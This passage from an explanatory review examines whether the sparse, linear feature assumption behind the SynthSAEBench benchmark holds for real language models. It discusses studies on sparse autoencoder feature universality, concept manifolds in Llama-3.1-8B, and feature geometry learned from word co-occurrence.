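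### Are real features sparse and linear?

SynthSAEBench assumes that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present this as a best case, and argue that an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. They attribute the bottleneck to the SAEs and their training rather than to the assumption. The results show that SAEs fall short even when the assumption is true, but if it is false for a real language model, that could make the problem worse.

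In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derive predictions from this assumption. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common, so features in a small SAE should reappear in larger ones. They test this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, and count two directions as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 latents.

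SAEs trained on different data also shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. These results are hard to explain if SAE features are arbitrary, though two directions with a similarity of 0.7 can still be about 45 degrees apart. Peng and colleagues did not run the same tests on data without sparse features, which would show how much SAEs agree even when there are no such features to find.

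There is good evidence that some concepts don't fit the assumption. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents days, temperatures, ages and colours along curves and surfaces. Moving the activations along a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes. They also found that SAEs split the curves and surfaces into overlapping fragments.

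Chanin cites earlier work in which SAEs trained with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Peng and colleagues explain this instability by arguing that an SAE that is too small recovers the most common features and fills the rest of its dictionary with mixtures. Bhalla and colleagues suggest instead that the same curve can be divided up in many equally good ways. Both explanations could be true of different concepts, but MCC only makes sense for concepts that fit the first, because a circle has no single correct direction for a latent to match.

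Even linear features may not point in random directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words that occur together in Wikipedia text. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months formed a circle. The overlap between related words' directions is useful rather than just noise, because it lets "December" help the network reconstruct "Christmas". This arrangement was most pronounced when the network had few dimensions or training penalised large weights. SynthSAEBench assigns directions without regard to which features fire together, so its overlap is nearly all noise. If language models arrange features as Prieto and colleagues' network does, an SAE that learns to ignore overlap could do well on the synthetic data but discard useful information in a real model.
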